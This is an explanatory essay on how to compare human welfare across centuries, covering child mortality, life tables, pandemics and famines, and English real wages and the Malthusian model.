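# Is the present unusually safe and prosperous? How to compare human welfare across centuries, and what the comparison says about technological risk

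## The claim and the choices behind any comparison of eras

Historians, economists and demographers compare human welfare across centuries to find out whether people today live better than people did in the past, and by how much. They compare one measure at a time, such as how many children survive, what a day's pay buys, how often people kill one another, or how satisfied people say they are. The best-known answer is that people now live longer, richer and safer lives than people in any earlier century. Some people take a long record of rising safety as a reason for confidence about the future risks from nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, while others think these dangers have no useful precedent.

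The economist Max Roser's *The short history of global living conditions* (Our World in Data, 2016, later updated) contains the standard figures. Child mortality, the share of newborns who die before their fifth birthday, fell worldwide from about 43 percent around 1800 to 4 percent in 2021. Nearly 80 percent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, consuming too little to meet basic needs; by 2019 fewer than 10 percent did. About 10 percent of people over 15 could read in 1820, compared with 87 percent now. Yet few people believe that the world is improving. In a 2015 survey, 10 percent of Swedes, 6 percent of Americans and 4 percent of Germans said that it was getting better.

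### What the claim includes

"Life has got better" can mean several things, which need different evidence. The most modest version is that life is better now than at some particular earlier date, such as 1800, and two good measurements are enough to support that. A much stronger version is that life is better now than in every earlier period. Scientific American's *Breaking News! The World Isn't Falling Apart* summarises the psychologist Steven Pinker's view this way, saying the world is better off "than it was at any other point in time". Defending this version requires some knowledge of every earlier period, including the very long one before farming and the last ten years.

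People often add that the improvement has been steady, which can be false even when conditions are far better at the end of the period than at the start. Many also say or assume that the improvement will last. Judging that takes more than past data, because it requires some explanation of what caused the improvement and whether that cause will continue to work.

Child mortality shows that conditions can improve greatly over the long run without improving steadily. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, report that more than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024. The rate has fallen by a factor of more than ten since 1800, but progress has recently stalled. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that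 the number of child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation, to 4.8 million. If that projection proves right, it will weaken the claim of steady improvement but leave the comparison with 1800 unchanged.

### Who holds what

Pinker is the most prominent defender of the claim. In *Progress*, a short piece adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people who follow the news will think the world is getting worse whether or not it is, because bad events tend to be sudden and good developments slow. He writes that "the answer is to count" the victims of violence, the sick, the starving and the poor as a proportion of the people alive, and see whether the numbers go up or down. Pinker defines progress, in a passage Kenworthy quotes, as an increase over time in the measurable things that make up well-being.

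Pinker accepts that the increase has been uneven. In a talk during the COVID-19 pandemic, reported by Scientific American, he granted that "there are setbacks" and showed life expectancy in wealthy countries over the 20th century. The deepest dip came from the influenza of 1918–1919, not from either world war, and life expectancy then resumed its rise. *How the world left Steven Pinker behind* (McRedmond, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he was still stressing that the world is not sliding backwards. Roser reads the evidence much as Pinker does, but writes that "no iron law" guarantees that living conditions will continue to improve.

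Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2015, opened his book *The Great Escape* (2013) by writing that life is better now "than at almost any time in history" (quoted in The New Republic's *What If Your Humanitarian Donations Are Making Things Worse?*). Ten years later, in an essay for Project Syndicate that the Bangladesh Post reprinted as *Global progress is in peril* (2023), he wrote that this verdict may have been true in 2013 but "probably is not today, even for the typical person". He lists slow growth, rising temperatures, returning infectious diseases, stagnant life expectancy, antidemocratic politics and the tension between the United States and China. The essay quotes his original sentence without the word "almost", which matters because the original claim could still be true after one bad decade.

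Deaton's doubt is also limited. He seems to think the recent past was better than 2023, but nothing in the essay suggests that 1800 or 1900 was. He calls the long-term trends of progress clear, and he guesses that life expectancy will resume its rise, probably more slowly. But he is no longer confident that the gains will continue, and he writes that people a thousand years from now, or much sooner, may see the last 250 years as "a bygone golden age".

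Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, finds in *Has life gotten better?* that nearly everything anyone can measure has improved or at worst stayed flat over the last couple of hundred years. The exceptions he lists include obesity and, since 1990, deaths from drug use. He reports much less about the ten thousand years before the industrial era. His table of sixteen aspects of life in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* has "unknown" in eight rows, including those for mental health, the treatment of children and how people judged their own lives. His best guess is that life got worse when farming began and is now better than it has ever been, but he thinks new evidence could easily change his mind about either.

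Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, thinks the standard account of poverty is wrong. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, argue that mass destitution was not the normal human condition before 1800, that it spread with conquest and dispossession after about 1500, and that lasting gains began only in the 1880s in north-western Europe and in the middle of the 20th century in poorer regions. But in *A letter to Steven Pinker*, Hickel calls the improvement in life expectancy, mortality and education "fantastic news".

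These writers agree more than their tone suggests. None of them thinks a child was more likely to survive in 1800 than now. They disagree about how bad the more distant past was, what caused the improvement, and how long it will continue. They are all writing about human welfare. Karnofsky thinks the trend for animals looks very different, mainly because of the rise of factory farming.

### Where the comparison starts

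Karnofsky recorded the first year of every figure in the part of *Enlightenment Now* where Pinker argues that the world has improved, excluding one from a webcomic. Of the 73 figures, he reports in *Has Life Gotten Better?*, 6 start before 1700. Only one starts before 1300, and it shows the size of the world economy, which doesn't directly measure anybody's welfare. Karnofsky doesn't fault Pinker for this, since Pinker's subject is the world since the Enlightenment. He also searched the Our World in Data website and found only a handful of relevant series that go back before 1300. In those, child mortality and human height look flat until about 1700.

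The missing centuries matter because two different histories fit the same chart from 1800 onwards. In one, life has been improving for as long as people have been accumulating knowledge, and the last two centuries are the steepest part of a long trend. In the other, ten thousand years of growing knowledge did little for the average person, and then something unusual happened. The first history would give us good reason to expect more science and technology to keep improving life, while the second gives us much weaker reason, because knowledge has brought such improvement only during a short and unusual period.

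The long-run data that exist favour the second history. In *Three wild speculations*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) collected six long-run measures of human well-being and power over the world, and found them roughly flat for millennia until a sharp turn sometime between 1800 and 1870. He summed up recorded history this way: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." He also warned that the older estimates are very uncertain, and that a line can look flat for lack of information. Average income, for example, seems to have fallen between 1000 and 1300. People at the time presumably felt the fall, but it is too small to see on a chart that runs to the present.

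A late start can also mislead by making a low point look normal. Sullivan and Hickel raise this objection, among others, to charts of poverty that begin in 1820. They cite estimates of GDP per capita, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population and adjusted for prices. Between 1700 and 1820 it fell by 43 percent in China, 28 percent in Peru, 32 percent in Mexico and 56 percent in South Africa. On a chart that begins in 1820, the recovery from those falls looks like progress. Sullivan and Hickel do not trust GDP as a guide to poverty themselves, so they are using the figures to argue against people who do.

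By the same estimates, China and India regained their earlier peaks in the 1960s and 1970s, and average incomes there have since risen far beyond them. So even if the comparison starts earlier, the present is still better than the past, but the improvement wasn't steady, at least for a large part of humanity. The earlier start also weakens any argument that credits the whole rise since 1820 to the economic system that was already in place while incomes there were falling.

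Roser starts 200 years ago because he argues that a shorter period misleads readers. Over 30 or 50 years, the world looks static, with rich regions in one place and poor regions in another, and readers wrongly conclude that it was always this way. This is a fair reason to go back at least as far as 1820, but not to stop there. The real obstacle to going further back is that the records run out.

### Whose lives, and how to add them up

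Roser wants "a history of everyone", which is usually written using world averages, but an average describes some populations better than others. On Roser's figures, more than a third of children in every country died before the age of five in 1800, so the world average described nearly every country reasonably well. Today it describes hardly any country well, because child mortality differs so much between them. Parrou and Kraus calculate that a boy born in Chad is 39 times more likely to die before five than a boy born in Norway.

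A person who cares most about the worst-off would compare the Chadian child, rather than the average child, with the children of 1800. The claim still holds on this measure. Norway loses fewer than one newborn in two hundred, so Chad's rate, 39 times as high, is still under one in five, well below the rate in the most fortunate country in 1800. The claim may not hold on other measures, and the groups that fall behind need not live in poor countries. Deaton points out that mortality keeps falling for Americans with a college degree, while those without one have been losing years of life since 2010, a difference that a national average does not show.

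Totals and rates can also move in opposite directions. In his letter to Pinker, Hickel uses a poverty line of $7.40 a day, far above the usual one. Between 1981 and 2013, the share of people below it fell from 71 to 58 percent, but their number rose from 3.2 to 4.2 billion. Hickel thinks the number is what counts if the goal is to end poverty, while Pinker wants victims counted as a proportion of the people alive.

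Both are partly right. The total measures how much deprivation there is in the world and how much work remains. The rate measures the odds that a person faces, which is what people have in mind when they ask whether it is better to live now or then. The rate seems better for comparing eras, because a total can rise just because the population grows, even if no one's life changes. Hickel's figures also imply that the number of people above the line more than doubled, from about 1.3 billion to about 3 billion, and it would be just as odd to treat that total alone as proof of success.

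The last, less familiar choice is whether an era's average should count each year equally or each person equally. This affects the result because the number of people alive can change a great deal during an era. An invented island can serve as an example, with the quality of life there scored from 0 to 10.

| Period | Length | People alive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old era, early part | 80 years | 1,000 | 8 |
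| Old era, late part | 20 years | 10,000 | 3 |
| New era | 100 years | 10,000 | 5 |

If every year counts equally, the old era averages (80 × 8 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 7, and the new era, at 5, is a decline. If each year is weighted by the number of people alive in it, the early part of the old era counts for 80,000 years of human life and the late part for 200,000. The old era's average is then (80,000 × 8 + 200,000 × 3) / 280,000, or about 4.4, and the new era is an improvement. The facts about the island are the same in both calculations, but the results differ because most of the people who lived in the old era lived in its bad final years, which are only a fifth of its calendar years.

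Real history is more lopsided than the island. In *The scope of human experience*, Fabiano and Clare (2023) estimated when human life-years were lived by multiplying estimated births in each period by estimated life expectancy. The period from 190,000 to 8,000 BC makes up about 95 percent of the time they cover but about 9 percent of the life-years. The period since 1750 makes up little more than a thousandth of the time but about a quarter of the life-years. People born since 1950 account for 15 percent of the life-years, including years they have yet to live. These numbers are rough. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) counts from 50,000 BC and arrives at a total less than half as large. It puts the halfway point of human experience at AD 1309, while Fabiano and Clare's table puts it somewhere between AD 1 and 1200. Karnofsky abandoned a chart of quality of life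 with years along the bottom because the time before farming took up nearly all of it, and drew another with people in place of years.

The right weighting depends on the question. Weighting by people is the right way to learn what life was like for a typical human being. Calendar time seems more relevant to judging how durable the present improvement is, because two centuries is a short test of any social arrangement, however many people live through it. The recent gains therefore look historically brief, even though they make up a large share of human experience.

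### What kinds of record exist

Official statistics that cover most of the world are recent. The United Nations series on deaths before the age of 15 begins in 1950, as Our World in Data's *Youth mortality rate* documents, and the World Bank's survey data on poverty begin in 1981. Some states counted their people far earlier, and Fabiano and Clare mention a Chinese census from AD 2. But governments took such censuses to levy taxes and had little reason to record deaths, so historians can estimate the size of an ancient population more confidently than they can estimate how long its members lived.

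In many Christian countries, the best evidence on survival before national statistics comes from parish registers, in which clergy recorded baptisms, marriages and burials. Each register covers one place and omits people outside the church. Still, researchers can use them to find errors in national estimates. Estimated GDP per capita in the Philippines, under Spanish and then American rule, rose by over 15 percent between 1820 and 1902. But Sullivan and Hickel cite parish records that suggest mortality also rose in this period, as commercial agriculture displaced peasant farming.

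Account books are the main source on living standards. Estates, religious houses and builders recorded what they paid for a day's labour and for goods such as grain, cloth or candles. Historians use these records to calculate real wages, meaning pay measured by the goods it buys. The estimates are weakest on the length of the working year. Records of annual earnings seldom survive, so economic historians usually multiply the daily wage by 250 days, as Sullivan and Hickel do. A labourer who found work on only 150 days earned 40 percent less than this method implies. Sullivan and Hickel's wage data are also for unskilled workers in towns, while most people at the time worked the land.

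Court records allow estimates of homicide rates from about 1300, but only for a few European countries. Karnofsky calls the time between the beginnings of farming and then the "mystery period". Even for classical antiquity, all of which falls within this period, the evidence is poor. Several papers he consulted conclude that little can be said about life expectancy in ancient Rome except that it was between 20 and 30 years.

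For still earlier times, the evidence comes from skeletons, which archaeologists use to estimate height, injuries and age at death, and from recent foragers, people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering and whom anthropologists have observed directly. Skeletons suggest a life expectancy at birth of around 20 years before farming, while studies of living foragers give more than 30. One analysis that Karnofsky quotes finds that by the age of 45 the death rates inferred from skeletons are over seven times those of living foragers, and it attributes this to biased samples or faulty methods of estimating age. Living foragers are an imperfect guide as well. Pinker has argued that they survive only in remote places that nobody else wanted, whereas many earlier foragers lived in rich river valleys, in larger and more settled groups.

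Long charts often join several of these sources in a single line. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* combines estimates from the Gapminder foundation, which begin in 1800 for most purposes, with United Nations figures, which begin in 1932 for some countries and later for others. It uses the United Nations figure wherever both exist. The practice is open and sensible, but the single line hides differences in how reliable the data are. Some aspects of welfare have no long-run data at all. Muehlhauser wanted to include the share of people living in slavery and how people felt about their lives, but left out both because he could find no usable global figures that went back far enough.

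## Comparing survival across eras

Survival is a good measure to start with because death is a definite event that people have often recorded. The usual summary is life expectancy at birth, which is easy to misread. A population with a life expectancy of 29 can have many grandparents and very few deaths at age 29.

### How a life table works

Demographers calculate life expectancy from a life table, which follows an imagined group of newborns until all of them have died. They divide the number of deaths at each age by the number of people living at that age to get a death rate. From these rates they work out what share of the people who reach each age die before the next. They apply these shares in turn to, say, 1,000 newborns, add up all the years the group lives, and divide by 1,000.

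The example below is invented and has three age groups, while a real table would have many more. Of 1,000 newborns, 270 die in their first year, at an average age of 0.3 years. Another 230 die before 15, at an average age of 6. The remaining 500 live to 55 on average.

| Age | Alive at the start | Deaths | Years lived by the group at this age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1,000 | 270 | 811 |
| 1 to 14 | 730 | 230 | 8,150 |
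| 15 and over | 500 | 500 | 20,000 |

The total is 28,961 years, or 29 per newborn. The average is 29 because half of the group dies at an average age of about 3 and the other half at an average of 55. Few of them die near 29, when death rates are low. Orzack and Levitis (2024) describe a U-shaped pattern that many researchers think holds in most or all human populations, in which death rates drop soon after birth, stay low well into adulthood and then climb.

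Period life expectancy is the average age at death of a hypothetical group that faces a single year's death rates throughout life. Children who grow up while death rates are falling will, on average, outlive the period figure for their birth year. In an epidemic year, the figure drops as if the epidemic would return every year for the rest of everyone's life.

Parish registers record deaths but not the size of the living population, so historians can't calculate death rates from them directly. They get round this with family reconstitution, a method that French demographers developed in the 1950s. They link all the entries for one family and count a child as at risk only while other entries show that the family still lived in the parish. If the families of 400 baptised children stayed through each child's first year, and the register records burials for 80 of those children within that year,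 infant mortality is 20 percent. For adults, historians usually start from a wedding and look for the burial. Families who moved away drop out of the sample, as do babies who died before baptism.

Parish records can leave out many infant and child deaths. The demographer John Knodel studied a Bavarian village where, from about 1750, married women had 5.6 children on average and lost 2.8 of them before age 15. According to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), Knodel warned that the clergy had often left out infant and child deaths in the decades before then, and he suspected that even the later figures were too low.

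### Half of all children

Most of the evidence on youth mortality in the distant past comes from one review. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, gathered published estimates of the share of newborns who died before about 15, roughly the age of sexual maturity. In the historical societies they covered, which go back some 2,500 years, about 27 percent died in their first year and about half died before 15. Among foragers, an average of 49 percent died before 15. Our World in Data describes the forager sample as 17 societies in one passage and 20 studies in another, but gives almost the same result for both.

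Child mortality estimates for individual past societies are fairly close together. Between 1750 and 1780, 40 percent of Swedish children died before 15, as did around 45 percent of French children at about the same time. Skeletons from the Nasca valley in Peru, about two thousand years old, suggest that almost half of children died before the end of puberty, and an Iron Age burial site on Mallorca suggests about half. Volk and Atkinson also found that human children had died at roughly the same rate as young Old World monkeys.

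The sample includes only societies where somebody kept records, a cemetery survived, or an anthropologist lived, so it is not random. All but one of the forager studies concern modern groups, who are an imperfect guide to ancient ones, although Volk and Atkinson tried to exclude groups whose survival had changed through outside food, medicine or sanitation. The one study of ancient foragers, who lived at Indian Knoll in Kentucky around 2500 BC, gives a higher figure of 56 percent.

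Infant deaths are the hardest to find. Infants' bones decay faster than adults' bones, families gave infants elaborate burials less often, and many written records leave them out. Volk and Atkinson therefore think their average mortality rates are more likely to be too low than too high. That seems right for written records, but cemeteries can also make child mortality look higher than it was. In a growing population, younger generations are larger than older ones, so children make up a larger share of burials than they would in a population of constant size with the same death rates.

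Birth rates offer an independent check on estimates of child mortality. If a population stays the same size, women have on average two children who live to become parents. With four births per woman, about half of the children must die young or remain childless, and with six births about two-thirds must. World population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and 1700, according to Our World in Data, so child deaths must have been very common wherever women had many children.

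But this check applies only to the long-run average. A region could have had much lower child mortality for two centuries and then lost the extra people to a plague or a famine. It is also unknown how many children the average woman had in most of prehistory. "Half" is best taken as a round figure for a range of perhaps 40 to 60 percent. That is precise enough to compare with the present, because the rate is about 15 percent in Niger, which has the highest youth mortality of any country today.

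### The decline since the eighteenth century

Sweden, which founded the first government office for population statistics in 1749, has the longest good national record. Our World in Data's *How often did parents see their children die?* puts child mortality there at about one in four through most of the 19th century, and at times much higher. This figure is not directly comparable with the 40 percent for the 18th century, which counts deaths up to age 15 instead of 5, but the later decline is too large for the different age limits to matter. Swedish women in the 19th century typically had more than four children and lost one before the age of five. Now there is about one such death for every 170 women.

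World estimates for the same period are much weaker. Our World in Data (2018) notes substantial uncertainty in the estimates for 1800, when the rate in some countries may have been as high as a half. For the early figures, Gapminder often had records only of infant deaths and used them to estimate deaths up to age five statistically. For other countries, it estimated deaths at each age from an estimate of life expectancy, using model life tables, which are standard patterns drawn from better-documented populations. Gapminder warns of large uncertainties, and Our World in Data drops the values that Gapminder labels as guesses or derives from life expectancy.

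Child mortality has fallen greatly even if the early estimates are far off. If the true world rate in 1800 was 30 percent instead of 43, it was still eight times the present rate. The estimates also consistently show that most of the proportional fall is recent. The rate fell by an average of about 0.4 percent a year between 1800 and 1950, from 43 percent to 23 percent, and has fallen by about 2.5 percent a year since. Our World in Data's *Almost one billion children have died globally since 1950* reports that 20 million children died in 1950 and about half as many in 2000. Annual child deaths have roughly halved again since 2000, although the world's population has more than tripled since 1950.

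The causes are hard to rank because many of them improved together. Our World in Data lists nutrition, vaccines, sanitation, health care, midwives, housing, prosperity and the education of mothers. Some medical advances came too late to explain the early decline in Europe. Doctors had no antibiotics until the 20th century, and for most of the 19th they could vaccinate only against smallpox. Food, clean water, hygiene and smallpox vaccination must account for much of the early fall, but historians still disagree about how much each contributed.

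The causes of the recent decline are clearer. Parrou and Kraus cite an estimate that vaccines have saved 154 million lives in fifty years. Progress has been fastest against infections that cheap measures can prevent or treat. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) presents United Nations estimates that, among children aged between one month and five years, the death rate from diarrhoea has fallen by 75 percent since 2000, from pneumonia by 63 percent and from malaria by 41 percent. Among newborns, deaths from premature birth have fallen by only 30 percent.

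A poor country can cut child mortality quickly without first becoming rich. Rwanda cut its rate from 184 to 38 deaths per 1,000 births after 2000, a reduction that took Sweden more than half a century. Parrou and Kraus give much of the credit to Rwanda's 58,000 community health workers, four in every village. Incomes and foreign aid also rose during those years, so it is unclear how much the health workers achieved by themselves.

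### Do adults live longer too?

A common objection is that people in the past who survived childhood lived about as long as people do now. The life table above shows why this is plausible. If deaths before 15 in that population fell from 50 percent to 4 percent and adults still died at 55 on average, life expectancy would rise from 29 to 53.

The world figures since 1950 do not fit the objection. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), a compilation of United Nations data, puts life expectancy at 46.4 years in 1950 and 73.8 in 2026. In 1950, 23 percent of newborns died before age five. If those children died at an average age of one, the rest had to reach about 60 on average. The same calculation for today, with just under 4 percent dying before five, gives about 77. So people who survive early childhood now live about 17 years longer than they would have at the death rates of 1950.

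The share of the total gain credited to childhood depends on the order of the calculation, because children who survive go on to live adult lives, which have also become longer. Childhood accounts for about 11 of the 27 years gained since 1950 if child deaths are reduced first, and about 15 if adult lives are lengthened first. Roughly half of the improvement since 1950 has therefore come after the age of five. Over the longer period, in which life expectancy rose from 29 to 74, childhood accounts for more than half of the gain in either order.

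Survival has improved less for young adults than for small children in recent decades. According to UNICEF, mortality between the ages of 5 and 24 has fallen by 47 percent since 1990, compared with about 60 percent for children under five. Mortality among men aged 20 to 24 has fallen by only 26 percent.

### Plague, influenza and famine

Life tables usually describe ordinary years. A person's safety also depends on the chance of a year in which much of the population dies, and a table based on a decade without such a year leaves out that chance.

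| Crisis | Estimated deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | About 25 to 50 million | About 30 to 60 percent of Europe |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | About 17 to 100 million | About 1 to 5.5 percent of the world |
| Famine in China, 1959–1961 | About 15 to 55 million | About 2 to 8 percent of China |
| Covid-19, 2020–2023 | About 22 million | About 0.3 percent of the world |

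Estimates of the Black Death's toll vary widely because the plague struck before parishes kept regular registers. Historians rely on manor rolls, tax lists and bishops' records of replacement priests, which survive for only some regions. England's population took more than two centuries to recover, partly because the plague kept returning. For the influenza of 1918, the uncertainty comes mostly from countries where many deaths went unregistered. India may have lost well over ten million people.

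Pandemic deaths are still difficult to count. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths beyond the number earlier trends would predict. Governments reported only 7.0 million deaths from Covid-19 in those years. The higher number includes deaths from undiagnosed infections and from disrupted health care. Since official counts in the 2020s were less than a third of the estimated excess, a sixfold range in estimates for 1918 is not surprising.

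Covid-19 also shows how period life expectancy exaggerates a short shock. According to WHO, the pandemic at its peak reversed nearly a decade of progress in life expectancy. But Gavi's *Global health progress has stagnated, putting countless lives at risk, WHO warns* reports an earlier WHO estimate that people lost 336.8 million years of life in 2020 and 2021, or about 16 days for each of nearly eight billion people. Life expectancy fell by much more because the calculation treats the death rates of 2021 as permanent. The loss was also very unequal, averaging more than 22 years per excess death.

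Famine has changed more than epidemic disease has. Failed harvests repeatedly killed people in Europe until the 19th century, and the Irish famine of 1845–1852 killed about a million people out of more than eight million. The Chinese famine of 1959–1961 killed more people than any other on record. Its effect appears in world life expectancy, which fell by about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960 in figures compiled by Statistics Times. Government policy caused much of that famine, so some counts of atrocities include it. No famine since has come close to its death toll, even though there are far more people to feed.

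Part of the reason is that hunger kills mostly by making infections more dangerous, so vaccines and clean water also protect hungry people. Better transport and organised relief have helped too. Hunger still kills directly, though. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) attributes more than 100,000 deaths of young children in 2024 to severe acute malnutrition itself, the group's first such estimate.

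In a stable population with a life expectancy of 29, about one person in 29, or 3.4 percent, dies every year. A plague that kills 40 percent of people therefore kills about as many as die in 12 ordinary years. Even in a century with a plague of that size, most people died of everyday infections, accidents and old age. Covid-19, by comparison, killed about as many people in four years as die from all causes in a little over four months. So the fall in everyday mortality, above all among children, has improved the average person's chances of survival more than the absence of great plagues has.

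That comparison is about averages, though. A society that loses 40 percent of its members in a few years suffers in ways it would not if the same number of deaths were spread over decades. Such losses are also rare, so a few generations without one are much weaker evidence of safety than the steady fall in child deaths, which is based on millions of separate cases every year.

### The slowdown since 2015

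About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns, according to WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026). That is 37.4 deaths per 1,000 births, or one child in 27. The rate is the lowest on record, but UNICEF calculates that it has fallen by only 1.5 percent a year since 2015, down from 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015. If the earlier pace had continued, the rate in 2024 would have been about 30 per 1,000, and nearly a million more children would have survived that year. The present pace is still more than three times the average between 1800 and 1950.

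The number of children dying before age five barely changed between 2022 and 2024. Arab News' *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026) lists 4.9 million deaths for 2022, 4.8 million for 2023 and 4.9 million for 2024. The apparent rise in 2024 may come from revised estimates, because the United Nations updates its figures with each report. *2024 Under 5 Child Mortality*, from the newsletter gdea, notes that a revision added about 209,000 deaths to the total despite real progress in 2024. The United Nations had raised its population estimate for sub-Saharan Africa, and more estimated births at the same death rate mean more estimated deaths.

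Several things probably contributed to the slowdown. The easiest deaths to prevent have become rarer, so a larger share of the remaining deaths are among newborns, where progress is slower. Sub-Saharan Africa now has 58 percent of all deaths under five, and as more of the world's births take place there, the world average falls more slowly even if every country keeps improving. Conflict also matters. UNICEF reports that fragile and conflict-affected countries have a quarter of the world's births and half of its under-five deaths. The pandemic disrupted health care too. The aid cuts of 2025 cannot have caused the slowdown, which began around 2015.

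Child survival could get worse. UNICEF's *The Child Survival Dividend* credits the fall in annual deaths from 10.1 million to 4.9 million over two decades to sustained spending on immunisation, nutrition, health systems and clean water. It argues that aid cuts, debt and inadequate domestic budgets are now dismantling those systems. UNICEF has an interest in this argument because it raises money for the work, but the mechanism is sound. Although the measles vaccine already exists, health workers have to deliver it to about 130 million more infants every year.

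The Gates Foundation's projection that child deaths would rise in 2025 comes from a different set of estimates. The foundation's *2025 Data Sources* (2025) explains that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, produced the projection in October 2025 using the funding cuts known by then. Devex's *Child deaths rise in historic reversal, Gates Foundation reveals* (2025) reports 4.6 million deaths for 2024 and 4.8 million for 2025, alongside a 26.9 percent fall in development aid. Comparing the United Nations figure of 4.9 million for 2024 with the foundation's 4.8 million for 2025 would wrongly suggest a decline, when the projection is for a rise of about 4 percent.

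Some later statements have treated the projection as an observed fact. News Ghana's *Gates Foundation Warns Child Mortality Rising as Global Health Progress Reverses* (2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, wrote in his 2026 letter that more children had died in 2025 than in the year before. The United Nations data cannot yet confirm this because the series ends in 2024, and Our World in Data does not expect to update its version until June 2027.

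The vaccination figures for 2025 are somewhat reassuring. allAfrica's *Global Childhood Immunization Coverage Inches Forward Despite Conflict and Hesitancy* (2026) reports UNICEF and WHO estimates that 85 percent of infants completed the three-dose course against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, one point more than in 2024 but one point below 2019. The number of infants who received no vaccine fell by nearly 750,000, to 13.5 million. These figures make a general collapse of child health services in 2025 unlikely, but deaths could still have risen by 200,000 because of malaria, malnutrition or poorer care at birth.

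## Comparing incomes across eras

Incomes are harder to compare across centuries than deaths, because the value of money changes and so do the things people can buy with it. Economic historians estimate past living standards in two main ways. One is to rebuild GDP per capita from estimates of what farms, mines, workshops and traders produced. GDP includes rents and profits as well as wages, so it can rise while most people get no richer. The other is to calculate real wages from what employers paid ordinary labourers. Real wages cover a large and fairly poor group, but they leave out people who worked for themselves. England is a good place to try both methods, because estimates of its output and wages go back to the 13th century.

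### How many days did people work?

To turn a day wage into a living standard, historians compare a year's pay with the cost of a fixed basket of goods:

baskets per year = (day wage × days worked) ÷ (daily cost of the basket × 365)

The economic historian Robert Allen drew up a widely used basket of goods that gives one adult 2,500 calories a day. A year's supply includes 234 kilograms of bread, 26 kilograms of meat and 182 litres of beer, along with linen, candles, fuel and a small allowance for rent.

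In the 1450s an English farm labourer earned 3.77 pence a day, and the basket cost 0.65 pence a day, or 237 pence a year. If he worked 250 days a year, as historians usually assume, he earned 943 pence, enough for almost four baskets. If he worked 150 days, he earned 566 pence, enough for only 2.4. Direct evidence on how many days people worked is scattered, but some of it suggests 165 days a year for medieval workers and 330 for workers in the Industrial Revolution.

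Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men whom employers hired by the year. The accounts give each man's cash pay for the whole year, so nobody has to guess how many days he worked. Many of these men also received food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the price of one of Allen's baskets. In the 1450s a typical man earned 247 pence in cash and received food and lodging worth 237, so his income came to about two baskets instead of four.

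Humphries and Weisdorf then assumed that men could move between annual and daily work, so that both paid about the same over a year. Dividing the annual income of 484 pence by the day wage gives a working year of about 128 days. The table shows the same calculation for six decades, along with the GDP per capita estimates that Humphries and Weisdorf use for comparison.

| Decade | Baskets per year, from day wage × 250 | Baskets per year, from annual contracts | Implied days of work | GDP per capita (1700 = 100) |
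|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1340–49 | 2.11 | 1.21 | 144 | 50 |
| 1450–59 | 3.97 | 2.04 | 128 | 66 |
| 1590–99 | 2.08 | 1.34 | 161 | 62 |
| 1700–09 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 239 | 105 |
| 1790–99 | 2.24 | 2.52 | 282 | 131 |
| 1840–49 | 2.71 | 3.83 | 353 | 172 |

The older method, which assumes labourers worked 250 days a year, makes a labourer in the 1450s look almost 50% richer than one in the 1840s. Under the new method, incomes nearly doubled between those decades, which fits the rise in GDP much better. The 250-day assumption hid this improvement by making medieval workers look too rich and industrial workers too poor.

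The improvement came from working more days, though. A day's wage bought nearly six days of the basket in the 1450s but only four in the 1840s. If medieval workers chose their free time, annual income exaggerates how much better off their descendants were, but if they couldn't find more work, the extra days were a real gain. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether people later worked more to buy new goods or because they had lost other ways of making a living.

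Some of the new figures look doubtful. A working year of 353 days would leave almost no Sundays free. The day wages exclude the hay and corn harvests, when pay was higher, so day labourers probably needed fewer days than the table implies. The estimate for the 1840s is based on only 20 annual payments. Since Humphries and Weisdorf value everyone's keep at exactly one basket, they would miss any improvement in the food that employers provided after the plague. Where the accounts value food and board, annual incomes are usually a little higher, such as 2.3 baskets instead of 2.0 in the 1450s.

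Day labourers may also have earned more than men on annual contracts, especially when workers were scarce. Humphries and Weisdorf tested a 25 percent premium for the years just after the plague. It would raise the average worker's income by about 15 percent, far too little to restore the older figures. Their main finding seems sound, even if the exact number of days is unreliable.

### The Malthusian model and the Black Death

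Wages rose after the Black Death and fell back in the 16th century, as an old theory predicts. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population responds to living standards. In a Malthusian economy, population growth eats up gains in output, so that incomes drift back towards subsistence. The model has four steps:

1. The amount of land does not grow. When more people work it, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so wages fall.
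2. When wages are high, the population grows faster, because people marry earlier or fewer of them die.
3. A better crop or tool therefore raises wages only for a time. The population grows until wages have fallen back, and the lasting result is more people at the old standard of living.
4. A plague has the opposite effect. The survivors have more land each and earn more, until the population recovers.

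Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, express the first step as an equation:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

W is the real wage, Z the amount of land and L the amount of labour. A is productivity, or how much people can produce from given amounts of land and labour, and α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. The comparison leaves out the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. With this α, halving the workforce multiplies the wage by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, which accounts for most of the rise in day wages between the 1340s and the 1450s.

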